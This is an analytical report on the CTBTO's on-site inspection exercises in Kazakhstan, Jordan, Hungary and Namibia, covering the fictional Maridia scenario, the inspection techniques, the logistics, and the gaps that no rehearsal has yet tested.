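The designers also had to imitate the radioactive debris of an explosion. Bowyer (2015) explains that the substitute had to be safe for everybody, affordable, and difficult enough to test the inspectors and their equipment. *Radionuclide observables during the Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* gives the simulated yield as 0.5 to 2 kilotons, so the fictional test was large enough for the monitoring network to detect anywhere.

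In the exercise's scenario, the treaty had been in force for six months. At 5:54 on the morning of 28 October, the monitoring network recorded a magnitude 4 event in the fictional state of Maridia, and it later detected xenon-133. Maridia's neighbour Alluvia detected the same gas at its own station and requested an inspection. Maridia called the accusation false and said it had always been a staunch supporter of the treaty.

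More than 200 people took part, and Labak and colleagues count over 250 experts from about 50 countries. Some were inspectors, and others played the Maridian side, controlled the scenario, evaluated the exercise or observed it. Maridia's team had only about 25 members, fewer than a real host would use, so many did several jobs. One member was Charles Carrigan, whose experiment at an old Nevada test site had shown how fast gas can rise through rock. His laboratory had developed the soil gas sampler that the inspectors used. The United States, which had stayed away in 2008, sent experts from its national laboratories.

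The inspection area lay about 100 kilometres south-west of Amman. It covered nearly 1,000 square kilometres, from the shore of the Dead Sea, 420 metres below sea level, to mountains more than 1,800 metres high. The area has natural sinkholes and landslides, which inspectors could mistake for traces of an explosion.

The organization spent four years preparing. In 2012 it rehearsed the launch, the entry into the country and the departure in Austria, and in 2013 it rehearsed the fieldwork in Hungary. CTBTO's *Frequently asked questions* gives a total of 28 weeks of build-up exercises and training, compared with about seven weeks before the 2008 exercise.

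### What the exercise played in full and what it shortened

The exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December, starting with the launch phase in Vienna. The organizers kept the launch and the entry close to the treaty's time limits but shortened the inspection.

| Stage | Limit in the treaty | In the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Council's decision | 96 hours from the request | The exercise began after the fictional vote |
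| Arrival at the point of entry | Six days from the request | 7 November |
| Start of work in the area | 72 hours from arrival | 11 November |
| Initial period | Up to 25 days from approval | 11 to 20 November |
| Continuation period | Up to day 60, or day 130 with an extension | 22 November to 4 December |
| Preliminary findings | 24 hours after the inspection ends | Both sides signed on 6 December |

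Published dates for the request differ slightly. Mackby dates the Council's approval to 3 November, while CTBTO's *High-level group observes IFE14's field activities* (2014) dates the request to 4 November. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (2014) reports that Oleg Rozhkov, who directed the on-site inspection division, said at a briefing that the request came five days after the first signals, which would make it 2 November. Whichever date is right, the team reached Jordan within the six days.

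The initial period lasted ten days, half the 20 days of fieldwork that a real team could count on before its progress report. This made the search harder and delays more damaging, since a host that wasted three days took away almost a third of the period.

### Arrival, the first flights and the seismic stations

The inspectors gathered at the airport in Amman on 7 November. Their 431 pieces of equipment had bar codes for quick checking, which should have helped to avoid the mismatched lists of 2008. CTBTO (2013) had planned 36 hours for entry formalities and travel to the inspection area, and another 36 to set up the base of operations. The base consisted of inflatable tents and container laboratories in a parking lot above the Dead Sea. Living conditions were much easier than on the Kazakh steppe because participants slept in a nearby hotel.

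Fieldwork began on 11 November, 14 days after the fictional explosion. If the explosion had been real, about 16 per cent of the xenon-133 and 76 per cent of the argon-37 would have been left by then.

One of the team's first jobs was to survey the whole area by helicopter with handheld cameras. A high-resolution camera failed on an early flight, and other faults delayed later ones. Even so, the first overflight revealed at least one feature that the inspectors marked on their map to check. Helicopters later carried gamma radiation detectors and multispectral cameras.

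At the same time the inspectors set up 18 aftershock stations. Spread evenly, these would be about 7.5 kilometres apart, compared with about 5 kilometres for the 40 stations that the CTBTO plans for a real inspection. Gestermann, Sick and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* that each station is a group of four sensors about 100 metres across, and that the team tried to record events as weak as magnitude −2.0. Each step of magnitude is a tenfold difference in the size of the waves, so at the same distance the waves from such an event would be a million times smaller than those from the original magnitude 4 event.

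Gestermann, Sick and colleagues reported in *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for On-Site Inspection* (2015) that the large differences in height in the mountains had led to "considerable limitations" that they had not expected after the build-up exercises in Austria and Hungary. Steep valleys probably restricted where the team could put its stations and made each one slower to reach. The equipment had worked in the earlier exercises, but the organization had learned little from them about how many stations a team could place in such terrain.

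Gestermann and colleagues also found that the inspectors needed precise records of the sensor network, because errors there make it harder to locate an aftershock. Recording one sensor 10 metres from its true position in a group 100 metres across could skew the estimated direction of a signal by up to about 6 degrees. That would shift the estimated location of an event 5 kilometres away by about 500 metres, and a team could then spend days searching the wrong area.

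Rodents bit through cables almost every day, and some data were lost. The network had still recorded four local events by 22 November. The inspectors identified one as an explosion and considered at least one other a possible aftershock.

### How the inspectors chose where to look

The team followed the CTBTO's information-led search logic and called its search zones polygons. Its first map, drawn from satellite images and other records, included the area around the estimated epicentre, several quarries and a recently constructed building. MacLeod, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Revisiting the On-site Inspection (OSI) Concept of Operations* that the team gave each zone an interest level from −1 (low) to 2 (primary interest) and reviewed the levels as results came in. The team defined 29 zones in the initial period and one more in the continuation period.

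The poster by MacLeod and colleagues illustrates the purpose of this system with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. An inspector who expects a test site may see one in an ordinary quarry. Inspectors had to frame each suspicion as a question, which was meant to guard against this. Missions to collect evidence that fades quickly could go ahead of others.

The inspectors met every morning and evening, and their leaders ranked the next missions in between. They also met the Maridians every day to discuss the next day's missions and proposals for the day after that. The Maridians therefore usually knew two days ahead where the inspectors wanted to go. That is enough time to arrange escorts and permits, but a guilty host could also use it to clean up a site or declare part of it closed.

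On most days four or five field teams went out, in convoys of five cars with Jordanian gendarmes. In ten days the inspectors completed 137 missions, including sampling and laboratory work at the base. Thirty-five were visits to look at places on the ground. The inspectors soon dropped some zones in the south of the area, where they had found nothing interesting, and began to concentrate on polygons 18 and 29.

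### A locked door, a loose cap and a closed quarry

In polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at newly laid stones and a locked, grated door in the side of a hill. The inspectors suspected a tunnel, so with Maridia's permission they pushed a tube past the door, drew out air and compressed it into a tank for laboratory analysis.

An inspector wiped a pipe above the door to check for traces of radioactivity, without asking permission to touch it, and its cap came off in his hand. Maridia's senior representative demanded an explanation, threatened to bar the inspector from the site and suggested that he might have to leave altogether. The inspector said the hinge had already been broken. The suggestion that he might have to leave had little legal basis, because a host can no longer object to inspectors at that stage. But the incident came at a bad time for the team, which was about to make a bigger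 request.

The inspectors wanted to bring two geoprobes into polygons 18 and 29. These are large machines, carried on flatbed trucks, that push holes up to about five metres into the ground to collect soil gas. The senior representative said permission would normally take three weeks. When the team asked to visit another location, he said local landowners objected. Such difficulties were partly real, since the inspectors also had to bargain with Bedouin herders and landowners to install equipment.

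The probes arrived on 26 November, after a delay of a few days. A three-week delay would have run past the end of the exercise. In a real inspection, a third of the xenon-133 present at the start of a delay would decay within three days, and only about 6 per cent would remain after three weeks.

Polygon 29 lay in an old quarry. When Maridia noticed the inspectors' interest, it declared a restricted-access site there, citing security risks. The inspectors could still see a pipe with wires coming out of it, cracked buildings and freshly ploughed land beside the site. Satellite images showed that somebody had improved the road since September. Mackby does not say whether the geoprobe later worked inside the closed site or next to it.

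### The progress report and the continuation period

The team's progress report of 22 November compared Maridia's explanations with the inspectors' findings. Maridia blamed an earthquake, noting that three tectonic plates meet in the region and that the event was close to known faults. It attributed the xenon in the air to a factory south-west of the country that had made molybdenum-99 for medical use from 20 to 31 October. Both explanations were plausible, but the inspectors reported a "discrepancy" between Maridia's account and what they had found, and said they had not finished collecting facts.

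The continuation period began the same day. A real Council would have had up to 72 hours to stop the inspection, so the exercise did not show how a team would use that time. Gregor Malich, the inspection team's leader, told his colleagues that Maridia seemed to want them out soon, so it was worth starting the more intrusive techniques.

One field team returned to the hill above the locked door to measure gravity. It marked the ground into squares of four square metres with stakes, tape and spray paint. Mackby says these surveys cover areas about the size of a football pitch, which would contain about 1,800 such squares. Another overflight and updated information from the data centre about the epicentre led the inspectors to drop or downgrade most of the remaining zones in the south.

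At polygon 29 the inspectors put tubes into the holes that the geoprobe had made and drew gas overnight into a large balloon. They then compressed the gas and took it to the base. By then, about a month had passed since the fictional explosion. If the explosion had been real, about 2 per cent of the xenon-133 and 56 per cent of the argon-37 would have remained.

### What the team found

By 2 December the laboratory had made several significant detections of xenon in soil gas from polygon 29. In all, it found xenon-133, xenon-131m (another radioactive form of xenon, which decays more slowly) and argon-37. An expert told Mackby that the levels "could be considered as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion", though Mackby gives no concentrations. She reports relevant gas only from polygon 29, so the tunnel door in polygon 18 was probably a false lead. The team had used a gravity survey and a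 place on its sampling schedule to investigate it.

The inspectors also found iodine-131, which nuclear explosions produce but which also has civilian uses. Maridia said it came from a spill during a groundwater study at the quarry. It could also argue that argon-37 occurs naturally in limestone, which contains a lot of calcium. The xenon was harder to explain. Maridia insisted that the xenon did not come from a weapon, but it now needed separate innocent explanations for the seismic event and for the xenon, iodine and argon, which had all been found in the same quarry.

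Both sides signed the preliminary findings on 6 December, though Maridia still denied that a test had taken place. If the inspection formally ended with the continuation period on 4 December, they missed the treaty's 24-hour limit for signing. The exercise did not include a Council decision, so nobody had to persuade 51 governments, some of them friendly to the accused state, that the evidence outweighed Maridia's explanations.

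The inspectors had to spread their sampling thinly. *Performances and lessons learned with a transportable radionuclide laboratory*, a 2015 conference poster, reports that the radionuclide laboratory analysed more than 150 samples and on-the-spot radiation measurements in four weeks, or about five for each of 30 zones if divided equally. Miley (2015) describes a radionuclide team of ten, a quarter of all the inspectors.

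### The evaluation and the lessons published afterwards

John Walker, who had played the inspected state's chief representative in the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan, led the 2014 evaluation. His team was to use documents, observations, interviews and questionnaires to measure progress since 2008 and identify remaining gaps. CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014) reports Walker's preliminary verdict that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and had clearly improved on both the 2008 exercise and the build-up exercises. The Commission planned workshops near Tel Aviv and in Vienna in 2015, followed by a new action plan by the end of that year.

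Experts who spoke to Mackby also thought well of the exercise, but they listed several faults:

- Some inspectors missed obvious signs.
- The team underestimated how long it would take to reach some places.
- It did not study the existing data closely enough to rule out places where nobody could have carried out a test.
- It took longer than expected to find the iodine-131 in polygon 29, and it should have taken more samples.
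- Some radiation detectors failed, probably because the staff had not run the equipment often enough while it was in storage.

Apart from the equipment failures, these were faults of judgement and planning. The inspectors worked 12 to 14 hours a day, and Carrigan complained that they had many techniques and very little time to use them. A real inspection would last longer, which would relieve some of this pressure, but the gas would keep decaying while the team caught up.

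Scientists who studied the sampling disagreed about how best to reduce the laboratory's workload. Inspectors can measure gamma rays on the spot, without taking a sample. *Comparing In situ gamma spectroscopy and laboratory assay of environmental particulate samples* (2015) found this method about as sensitive as laboratory analysis for many substances, and suggests that inspectors use it to decide where to take samples. The journal article on radionuclides, which looked at 17 substances that indicate a nuclear test, found laboratory analysis more sensitive and judged it the best technique in the time available. Inspectors can combine the two methods by using quick on-site measurements to choose where to sample and laboratory analysis to determine what is there.

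The organization had redesigned its data handling after 2008, but Peter Sankey, a British scientist who helped write the scenario, said during the exercise that the team still needed to upload and process information faster. Sussman (2015) noted that this was the first Integrated Field Exercise to involve the support centre in Vienna and the International Data Centre, and recommended that inspections make better use of the centre's data. Friese (2015), in *An Analysis of Radionuclide Laboratory Operations in Future Integrated Field Exercises*, called for re-examining the laboratory's procedures, equipment and inspector training.

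### Is it now "absolutely hopeless" to hide a test?

Before the fieldwork began, Rozhkov announced that the exercise would prove inspections to be a viable deterrent. In the CTBTO's closing announcement, Lassina Zerbo, who then headed the Commission's staff, said that trying to conceal a nuclear explosion from the organization was now "absolutely hopeless" and that the organization had mastered every component of verification. The organization had a reason to want a strong result, because doubts about verification had played a major part in the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999, according to the CTBTO's own list of frequently asked questions.

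There is real evidence for Zerbo's view. Only the controllers knew the script. The inspectors had half the normal time to search difficult terrain, and the host delayed them and closed part of the most important site. They still ended up at the quarry. MacLeod told IPS that the 2008 exercise had been a "test drive around the block" by comparison.

But the designers wanted the inspectors to have a fair chance. Hawkins said the scenario had to be logical enough to let them narrow the search area, and the controllers fed in information to keep the exercise within its script. A government hiding a test would try to keep inspectors from narrowing the search. The inspectors may also have guessed that there was an explosion to find, since the Commission had already run a large exercise without one and now wanted to try out nearly every technique.

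The most important limit on the claim is that the gas was injected. This tested whether the laboratory could recognize xenon and argon, which the 2008 exercise had not tested, but not whether a real explosion would have left gas in the samples. Tight rock might have kept it underground, or it might have surfaced through a crack that nobody sampled. The geophysical finds have a similar weakness. Malich said his team had found signs consistent with a recent underground nuclear explosion, but the planted targets that Labak and colleagues mention are shallow objects such as pipes and casings. Finding these does not show that inspectors could find a cavity hundreds of metres down.

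The script also assumed that the explosion was large enough for the network to notice, that the Council had voted for the inspection, and that the site lay inside the inspection area. A violator would try to prevent all three. A smaller test, for example, might never lead to a request for an inspection. One exercise is also very little evidence about how often inspectors would succeed, because a team that finds the site only half the time could easily have succeeded in Jordan.

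Rozhkov's claim that inspections can deter a violator is easier to defend than Zerbo's, because even a moderate risk of discovery may deter a government. The exercise gives some support to Rozhkov's claim for a test that the network has detected and roughly located. The size of the risk depends on whether the gas escapes and how far the host cooperates, and the designers had decided whether the gas would escape before the inspectors arrived.

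## Which parts of an inspection have been rehearsed, and which have not?

The exercises have covered almost every technique the Protocol allows and most of what a team does between landing and signing its preliminary findings. Nobody has rehearsed drilling. No exercise has started with a real surprise, lasted as long as a full inspection or ended with governments arguing over the findings. The Commission planned the 2026 exercise in Namibia with better equipment than the earlier two, but no evaluation of it seems to be public yet.

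### The techniques, from 2008 to 2026

On a 2025 conference poster, Summers and Bramnik of the CTBTO's on-site inspection division noted how far inspectors had used each of the Protocol's techniques in 2008 and 2014, and what would be available in 2026. The table shortens their wording. Its last column is a plan from before the exercise in Namibia, so it does not show what inspectors used there.

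| Technique | 2008 | 2014 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position finding | Full | Full | Full |
| Visual observation | Full | Full | Full |
| Video | None | Part | Full |
| Still photography | Full | Full | Full |
| Multispectral and infrared imaging | None | At least part | Full |
| Gamma surveys | Limited | Full | Full |
| Environmental sampling | Limited | Full | Full |
| Radioxenon | None | Full or part | Full |
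| Argon-37 | Demonstration only | Full or part | Outside laboratories only |
| Aftershock monitoring | Full | Full | Full |
| Resonance seismometry | None | None | Part |
| Active seismic survey | None | Part | Full |
| Magnetic mapping | Part | At least part | Full |
| Gravity mapping | None | Full | Full |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited | Full | Full |
| Electrical conductivity | Part | Part | Full |
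| Drilling | None | None | Concept only |

Of these 17 entries, four were at full scale in 2008 and eight in 2014. Fourteen were due to be fully available in Namibia.

The most important advance was in measuring radioxenon. The inspectors did not measure it in 2008. In the 2014 exercise in Jordan, they found it in samples to which the controllers had added gas, but they relied on support from governments to do so, as they did for five other techniques, including gamma surveys and infrared imaging. The organizers of an exercise can wait for a government to lend an instrument, but a real inspection would leave only a few days for this, and a government might hesitate to lend equipment for an inspection of an ally.

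Government support no longer appears in the plans for 2026, but they rely on contractors to supply the vibration source for active seismic surveys and to carry out magnetic mapping from the air. Both techniques belong to the continuation period, so the CTBTO would have a few weeks to bring the contractors in. It would still need companies willing to work at short notice in a country under suspicion.

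The ability to measure argon-37 in the field seems to have declined since 2014, when inspectors did it with help from governments. For 2026, Summers and Bramnik list only analysis outside the host country and describe the field capability as "in development". Only about 13 per cent of the argon decays during a week in transit. The delay matters more, because the team would have to decide where to sample next without knowing the last result. Late in an inspection, when most of the xenon has decayed, the team would depend heavily on argon-37 but could not measure it on site.

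No exercise before 2026 included drilling or resonance seismometry. Drilling is the more serious gap, because a sample from the cavity could be the strongest evidence an inspection can produce. A crew could first rehearse without any radioactivity by trying to hit a small marked target 200 metres down in clean rock. This would at least show how long it takes to bring in a rig and how accurately the crew can steer the drill.

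The ratings record whether inspectors used a technique and are a poor guide to how well it worked. Summers and Bramnik count visual observation as fully played in 2008, although they note that there was not yet a method for doing it on the ground. They credit the 2014 exercise with a full set of 50 aftershock stations, but the inspectors had set up 18 in the initial period, so 50 may be the number they had available. Summers and Bramnik were also rating their own division's progress.

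Even these ratings do not support Zerbo's claim after the exercise in Jordan, quoted by IPS, that inspections had reached "the same high level" as the monitoring network. The network was already recording real earthquakes and explosions every day, whereas the inspectors had never tried two of their techniques and needed outside help with six others.

### The steps before and after the fieldwork

An inspection also depends on what happens in Vienna before the team leaves. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) lists the steps the staff rehearsed in 2008 and in a separate April 2012 exercise that covered only the launch.

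| Step | 2008 exercise | 2012 launch exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request and open the support centre | Played | Played |
| Vote in the Executive Council | Scripted | Scripted |
| Write the mandate and the first inspection plan | Played | Played |
| Choose the inspectors | Done in advance | Partly played |
| Choose, certify and pack the equipment | Done in advance | Partly played |
| Ship the equipment | Done in advance, outside the treaty's time limits | Loading only |
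| Move the team to the point of entry | Played | Tickets checked only |

The 2012 exercise gave the staff more freedom than a scripted demonstration would have, because they could make their own decisions and had to act on the consequences. Some of them formed a core inspection team that began planning before the other inspectors could have reached Vienna, since the treaty's deadlines leave no time to wait for everyone.

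No single exercise has combined the launch and the fieldwork while keeping to the treaty's deadlines throughout. MacLeod told the workshop that the 2014 exercise would not include the full launch. The participants accepted that the staff would have to select people, obtain visas and ship equipment in advance. Preparing in advance is reasonable for an exercise involving hundreds of people, but it means the six-day deadline for arrival has been tested only in parts.

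The final steps have been rehearsed even less. In 2008 the two sides went through the preliminary findings, but nobody practised the formal procedures for leaving the country. A second exercise in 2012 covered dismantling the base and departing. According to Sweeney's list, the planners of the 2014 exercise left out the later steps of sending the inspection report to the member states and having the Council review it.

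The 2012 exercises also rehearsed dealing with the press. Participants playing journalists ambushed the inspectors, and the team leader had to hold a press conference with the host. The exercises tested confidentiality much less rigorously. The launch exercise used a single level of secrecy for all documents, although a real inspection would involve intelligence from the requesting state as well as the host's secrets. The workshop called more testing of confidentiality "critical".

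### The 2024 build-up exercise in Hungary

The last rehearsal before Namibia took place around Gyöngyös, about 80 kilometres from Budapest, in the summer of 2024. Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024) describes a three-week simulation with more than 130 participants from 42 countries, including 40 surrogate inspectors. The CTBTO brought nearly 100 tonnes of equipment and set up a 6,000-square-metre base. The aim was to try out new and updated techniques together in moderately mountainous country.

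The inspection area measured 382 square kilometres. That gave each of the 40 inspectors less than 10 square kilometres to cover, compared with 25 in an area of the maximum size. The smaller area suits a test of whether instruments, data systems and teams work together, but it makes the search much easier, because the team has fewer places to rule out before the radioactive gas decays.

The Commission was then preparing for a large exercise in 2025, which it later moved from Sri Lanka to Namibia and postponed by a year. When it announced the new dates, it called the Hungarian exercise the "final preparatory step" (CTBTO, 2025). More than two years therefore passed between the last combined rehearsal and the start in Namibia, compared with about a year and a half before the exercise in Jordan. Summers and Bramnik mention smaller preparations for 2026, such as field tests of overflights and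 communications in Namibia, but these could not show how a whole team would work together.

### Namibia, October and November 2026

The third Integrated Field Exercise began on 10 October 2026 and was due to end on 20 November. Summers and Bramnik say it aimed to demonstrate and assess what the CTBTO can do now, and to find what it needs to develop before the treaty enters into force. It was also meant to measure progress since 2015 and to check that older skills had not been lost.

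Floyd told Chernenko that the 250 or so participants came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Under the plans, about a third were to be Commission staff. The point of entry was at Walvis Bay, a port on the Atlantic coast, and the base of operations was at Swakopmund, with support from Vienna and the CTBTO's test centre at Seibersdorf in Austria.

Hartman (2026) reports in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that by 16 October the teams had started searching an area of about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. If fieldwork continued almost to the end of the exercise, the inspectors had up to five weeks, longer than in Kazakhstan or Jordan. Hartman puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars, very roughly 9 million US dollars.

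The location added a difficulty that earlier exercises lacked. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) describes an area from the Khan River and the Khan Mine to the Rössing uranium mine and the Valencia project, with desert, rocky ground, dry riverbeds and soil naturally rich in uranium. Uranium in the soil raises gamma readings and produces radon, so inspectors would find it harder to treat either as a clue to a nuclear test. The mines also made the setting more realistic, since a mining district is a good place to hide a test.

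The same newspaper reported that the exercise would use artificial data and involve no nuclear material, radiation or explosives. If that is accurate, the Namibian exercise was less realistic in two respects than the 2014 exercise in Jordan, which used real chemical explosions and real radioactive gas. Even if the xenon equipment in Namibia was complete, it may have had nothing to detect, in which case the controllers would have supplied the results, as they did in 2008.

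A newspaper reassuring local residents may have simplified, though. Floyd said only that there was no nuclear material, and the controllers could have added a little radioactive gas to samples inside the laboratory without affecting the surroundings. The evaluation should settle this. Any blasting at the mines during the exercise would have given the seismometers real signals that the designers had not planned, much like the small local explosions in Kazakhstan.

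The public statements from October and early November give the purpose of the exercise but no findings. Africanews reported on 5 November that the exercise would prove whether the inspection system can work when needed. That judgement will depend on external evaluators, whom the CTBTO included among the participants. The reviews of both earlier exercises ran well into the following year, so the main conclusions from Namibia may not appear before 2027.

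The evaluators will need a standard to judge by. At the 2012 workshop, John Walker, who later led the evaluation in Jordan, pointed out that words such as "timely" and "effective" still needed definitions. Without them, evaluators can easily call an exercise a success just because it was completed.

### What no rehearsal has tested

The CTBTO announced the dates of the exercise in Namibia more than ten months ahead, so the exercise did not rehearse a launch without notice. Xinhua reported that the 150 tonnes of equipment travelled by sea and air. A ship needs weeks for that journey, so the transport cannot show whether the equipment would arrive within six days of a request. A launch without notice would also test how many trained inspectors answer the telephone, hold a valid passport and can leave their jobs at once. An unannounced call to everyone on the roster would be a cheap way to find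 out. At the 2012 workshop, a staff member, Gavish, recommended updating the roster especially before call-up exercises, which would make the results look better than they would on an ordinary day.

No team has yet faced a host that truly obstructs it, with customs officers, air traffic controllers or police under orders to slow it down. In Kazakhstan and Jordan, the obstruction came from players who wanted the exercise to continue. Summers and Bramnik explain that the designers prepared interventions to "expedite, disturb or otherwise steer" the inspectors in Namibia, so some of the obstruction was probably scripted. The controllers could also end any obstruction that threatened the exercise. The real host, Namibia, helped by having its ministries brief nearby towns, and the CTBTO planned training for local experts.

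No exercise has included radioactive gas moving through rock. Inspectors could practise on a release like the one in Carrigan's Nevada experiment if controllers pumped a harmless tracer into the ground without telling them where. They would then have to find the gas as well as analyse it.

The late weeks of an inspection are the least practised. The treaty allows 130 days, but the Namibian exercise lasted six weeks, including travel and setting up the base. Few specialists could stay for the full 130 days, so the CTBTO would have to replace the rest while keeping to the limit of 40 team members in the country. MacLeod said in 2012 that he was considering such rotations for the coming exercises. New arrivals would need to understand weeks of earlier findings, and a mistake at the handover could send them back to places already ruled out. Drilling, the least practised technique, would probably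 also take place in these late weeks.

All three large exercises took place in dry, mostly open landscapes, so inspection in wet or thickly overgrown country has not been rehearsed at full scale. Heavy rain and dense vegetation would hide more of the evidence on the ground and slow the field teams. Moving an exercise from Sri Lanka to Namibia removed a chance to test this.

No report mentions a rehearsal of the political debate in the Council over an inspection's result. The Council's procedures do not exist yet, because it is supposed to write them once the treaty is in force. According to Floyd, some participants in the Namibia exercise played the states that had asked for the inspection, so the exercise may have included some of their pressure on the team. About 80 ambassadors, officials and experts were also due to visit, to watch demonstrations.

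The signatory states could rehearse such a debate in Vienna without moving any equipment. Delegates could review the findings from the Jordanian quarry and Maridia's explanations, then decide whether a violation had occurred. The exercise would show how they handle evidence that is strong but open to dispute. It would probably understate the difficulty, since delegates in an exercise have no ally to protect and no instructions from their capitals.

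## What do the exercises show about moving and supporting a team in time?

The exercises have shown that the CTBTO can set up a large base and keep 40 inspectors working from it for weeks, but not that it could get the team and its equipment to a suspected site in time. A real team must reach the point of entry within six days of the request, but for the large exercises CTBTO staff chose the inspectors and shipped the equipment well in advance.

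The organization has known about this problem since its first large exercise. *On-Site inspections as a tool for nuclear explosion monitoring* (Arndt, Gaya-Pique and colleagues, 2009) lists time among the main difficulties of an inspection, both before the team leaves and in the field.

### What each exercise took to mount

The table covers the three large exercises and the two smaller ones with a known weight of equipment. A dash marks a missing figure.

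| Exercise | Equipment | People | Cost | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2008 | — | 185 to 200 | About $6 million, plus contributions from the EU and eight states | Three years |
| Austria, September 2012 | 65 tonnes | More than 90 | — | Part of the preparation for Jordan |
| Jordan, 2014 | 431 items | More than 200 | About $10.3 million, including contributions in kind | Four years |
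| Hungary, 2024 | Nearly 100 tonnes | More than 130 | — | Part of the preparation for the third large exercise |
| Namibia, 2026 | About 150 tonnes | About 250 | 150 million Namibian dollars, very roughly $9 million | More than three years, the last ten and a half months with Namibia confirmed |

The costs of the exercises in Jordan and Kazakhstan are hard to compare. The estimate Kimball reports for Jordan includes in-kind contributions from nine states and the European Union, while the figure for Kazakhstan leaves out contributions from others.

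The weights probably overstate what a real team would need in its first week. Much of the equipment at an exercise is for people who would not attend an inspection, such as evaluators and the controllers who run the scenario. Instruments for the continuation period could presumably follow later. But the CTBTO moved 65 tonnes in September 2012 for an exercise in which the inspectors took no measurements or samples, so the base and its supplies seem to weigh a great deal on their own.

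A Boeing 747 freighter carries a little over 100 tonnes, so two flights could move everything that went to Namibia, and weight alone would not prevent a team from arriving within six days. It is harder to get the right equipment certified, packed and loaded onto a chartered aircraft that has permission to land.

### Preparing to leave

The CTBTO rehearsed the launch in April 2012, mainly as a command-post exercise. According to Sweeney, the support centre and the core inspection team generally completed their tasks within the treaty's time limits.

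The logistics team had a list of key tasks for the first 120 hours after the request. If a real launch took all 120 hours, only 24 would remain for the flight and any delay on the way.

The weakest part of the launch was the equipment list. The database meant to produce it was not fully working, and the logistics team had major problems preparing the list. Such problems could delay a real inspection, because the host may exclude any equipment the mandate does not name.

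The staff had corrected the list by September, when they rehearsed entry and departure. They also had the equipment inventoried, maintained and sealed three to four weeks beforehand. A real launch would not leave time for this, so the CTBTO would have to keep a full set of equipment in that condition all the time to get the same result.

The certification procedure follows this idea. It has six stages, but the staff would complete all the slow work, such as testing, calibration and decontamination, before any request arrived, leaving only the paperwork and a signature. Experts at the 2012 workshop also wanted a short equipment list in the mandate, with the details in separate documents attached to each container.

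Today the CTBTO stores equipment at its test centre in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. The other remedies are containers designed for rapid transport, the support centre, contracts with carriers and the standing flight clearances that the treaty requires. The staff have tested some of these measures under time pressure far more than others.

| Remedy | Test against the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support centre | April 2012 | Generally kept to the deadlines |
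| Equipment list | April 2012 | Major problems, corrected by September |
| Packed containers | Loading only, April 2012 | Says little about delivery abroad |
| Contracts for aircraft and shipping | No short-notice test reported | Workshop speakers considered standing contracts vital |
| Standing flight clearances | Flight plan simulated, April 2012 | States owe them only once the treaty is in force |

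For the Namibia exercise, the staff spent many months negotiating contracts for shipping, aircraft, transport and accommodation. Summers and Bramnik noted in 2025 that all of these still needed the Namibian government's approval. A real inspection would have to use contracts that already existed.

Customs may cause delays even when a country wants the equipment. In 2025 the CTBTO delivered 350 shipments to 63 countries that host monitoring stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It still says fast customs clearance is essential to avoid disruption, and it has agreements in force with only 42 of the 89 countries that host stations. Once in force, the treaty would give an inspection team stronger rights than those that apply to these shipments today, but the team would still depend on local customs officials to apply unfamiliar rules quickly.

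### From the airport to the first day of work

In September 2012, more than 90 people spent seven working days in Austria rehearsing the steps before and after the fieldwork. They checked the equipment, handed over the mandate, negotiated with people playing the host country, and put up and took down 17 tents. Austrian soldiers helped, but a team in an unfriendly country could not count on such help.

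Checking the equipment was one of the two main weaknesses that the 2012 workshop identified. In Kazakhstan, the inspectors had already lost a morning and their first planned overflight because of broken seals and mismatched lists. The treaty's timetable leaves about 12 hours for the check at the point of entry. If a host wanted to examine each of the 431 items that went to Jordan, one checker would have to finish an item every 100 seconds. Ten checkers working at once would have almost 17 minutes per item, but the team would need enough people to escort them all.

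The workshop's suggestions for saving time were mostly simple:

- The team should start the check immediately and negotiate other matters at the same time.
- A senior inspector should be present throughout, and somebody should record every seal that the host opens.
- The staff should photograph how they packed each container, so that inspectors can repack it quickly.
- If both sides agree, somebody from the host's government could watch the packing in Austria.

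The last suggestion could save the most time, but it depends on a cooperative host. It would also be hard to arrange within a few days, because staff might have to finish packing before the Council voted.

The participants also tried sending a small advance party to look for a site for the base. The party had specialists in operations, radiation and visual observation, but the workshop concluded that it also needed at least one person with logistics experience. Its members should have authority to agree changes with the host on the spot, so that they don't have to refer every problem with the ground or the access road to the team leader.

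The large exercises give some evidence of how long these steps take. The inspectors in Kazakhstan only just met the 72-hour limit for starting work. In Jordan, fieldwork began on the fourth day after arrival, so the team seems to have missed the limit by at least a few hours. In both cases the heavy equipment had travelled in advance and the real government wanted the exercise to succeed. A real team would have less time to prepare and might face a host that was in no hurry.

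A host acting in good faith could also struggle to prepare in time. Kozma, a CTBTO staff member, pointed out at the workshop that a state might have as little as six days to arrange transport, brief its officials and protect its secrets. The staff proposed sending the state a detailed list of the help they would need as soon as the inspection request arrived, before the Council voted. The state could ignore the list, but would then have even less time to prepare if the Council approved the inspection.

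Namibia had months to prepare for its exercise, so its preparations are little evidence of what a government could organize in six days. Namib Times' *Namibia to Host Historic Global Nuclear Monitoring Exercise* (2026) describes a committee from several ministries that visited three towns to explain the exercise to residents. The government also planned a media centre with daily briefings.

### Aircraft and weather

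An early overflight lets inspectors see the whole area before they decide where to go, so losing the aircraft slows the search. The storm in Kazakhstan grounded the only helicopter for at least two days. In a real inspection, two days would be a tenth of the fieldwork time before the progress report. A second helicopter would not have recovered all of that time, because during the worst of the storm the inspectors could not work on the ground either.

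A host that supplies the aircraft gains some control over the work. It could choose a type that does not suit the cameras, or report a technical fault that the inspectors could not check. At the 2012 workshop, Rowlands, of the CTBTO, described plans to mount cameras on the outside of the aircraft and said the staff still had to write instructions for different types. For Namibia, Summers and Bramnik planned to rent aircraft and test the overflights in the country beforehand. This was sensible for an exercise, but a real team might first see its aircraft on the day of the flight.

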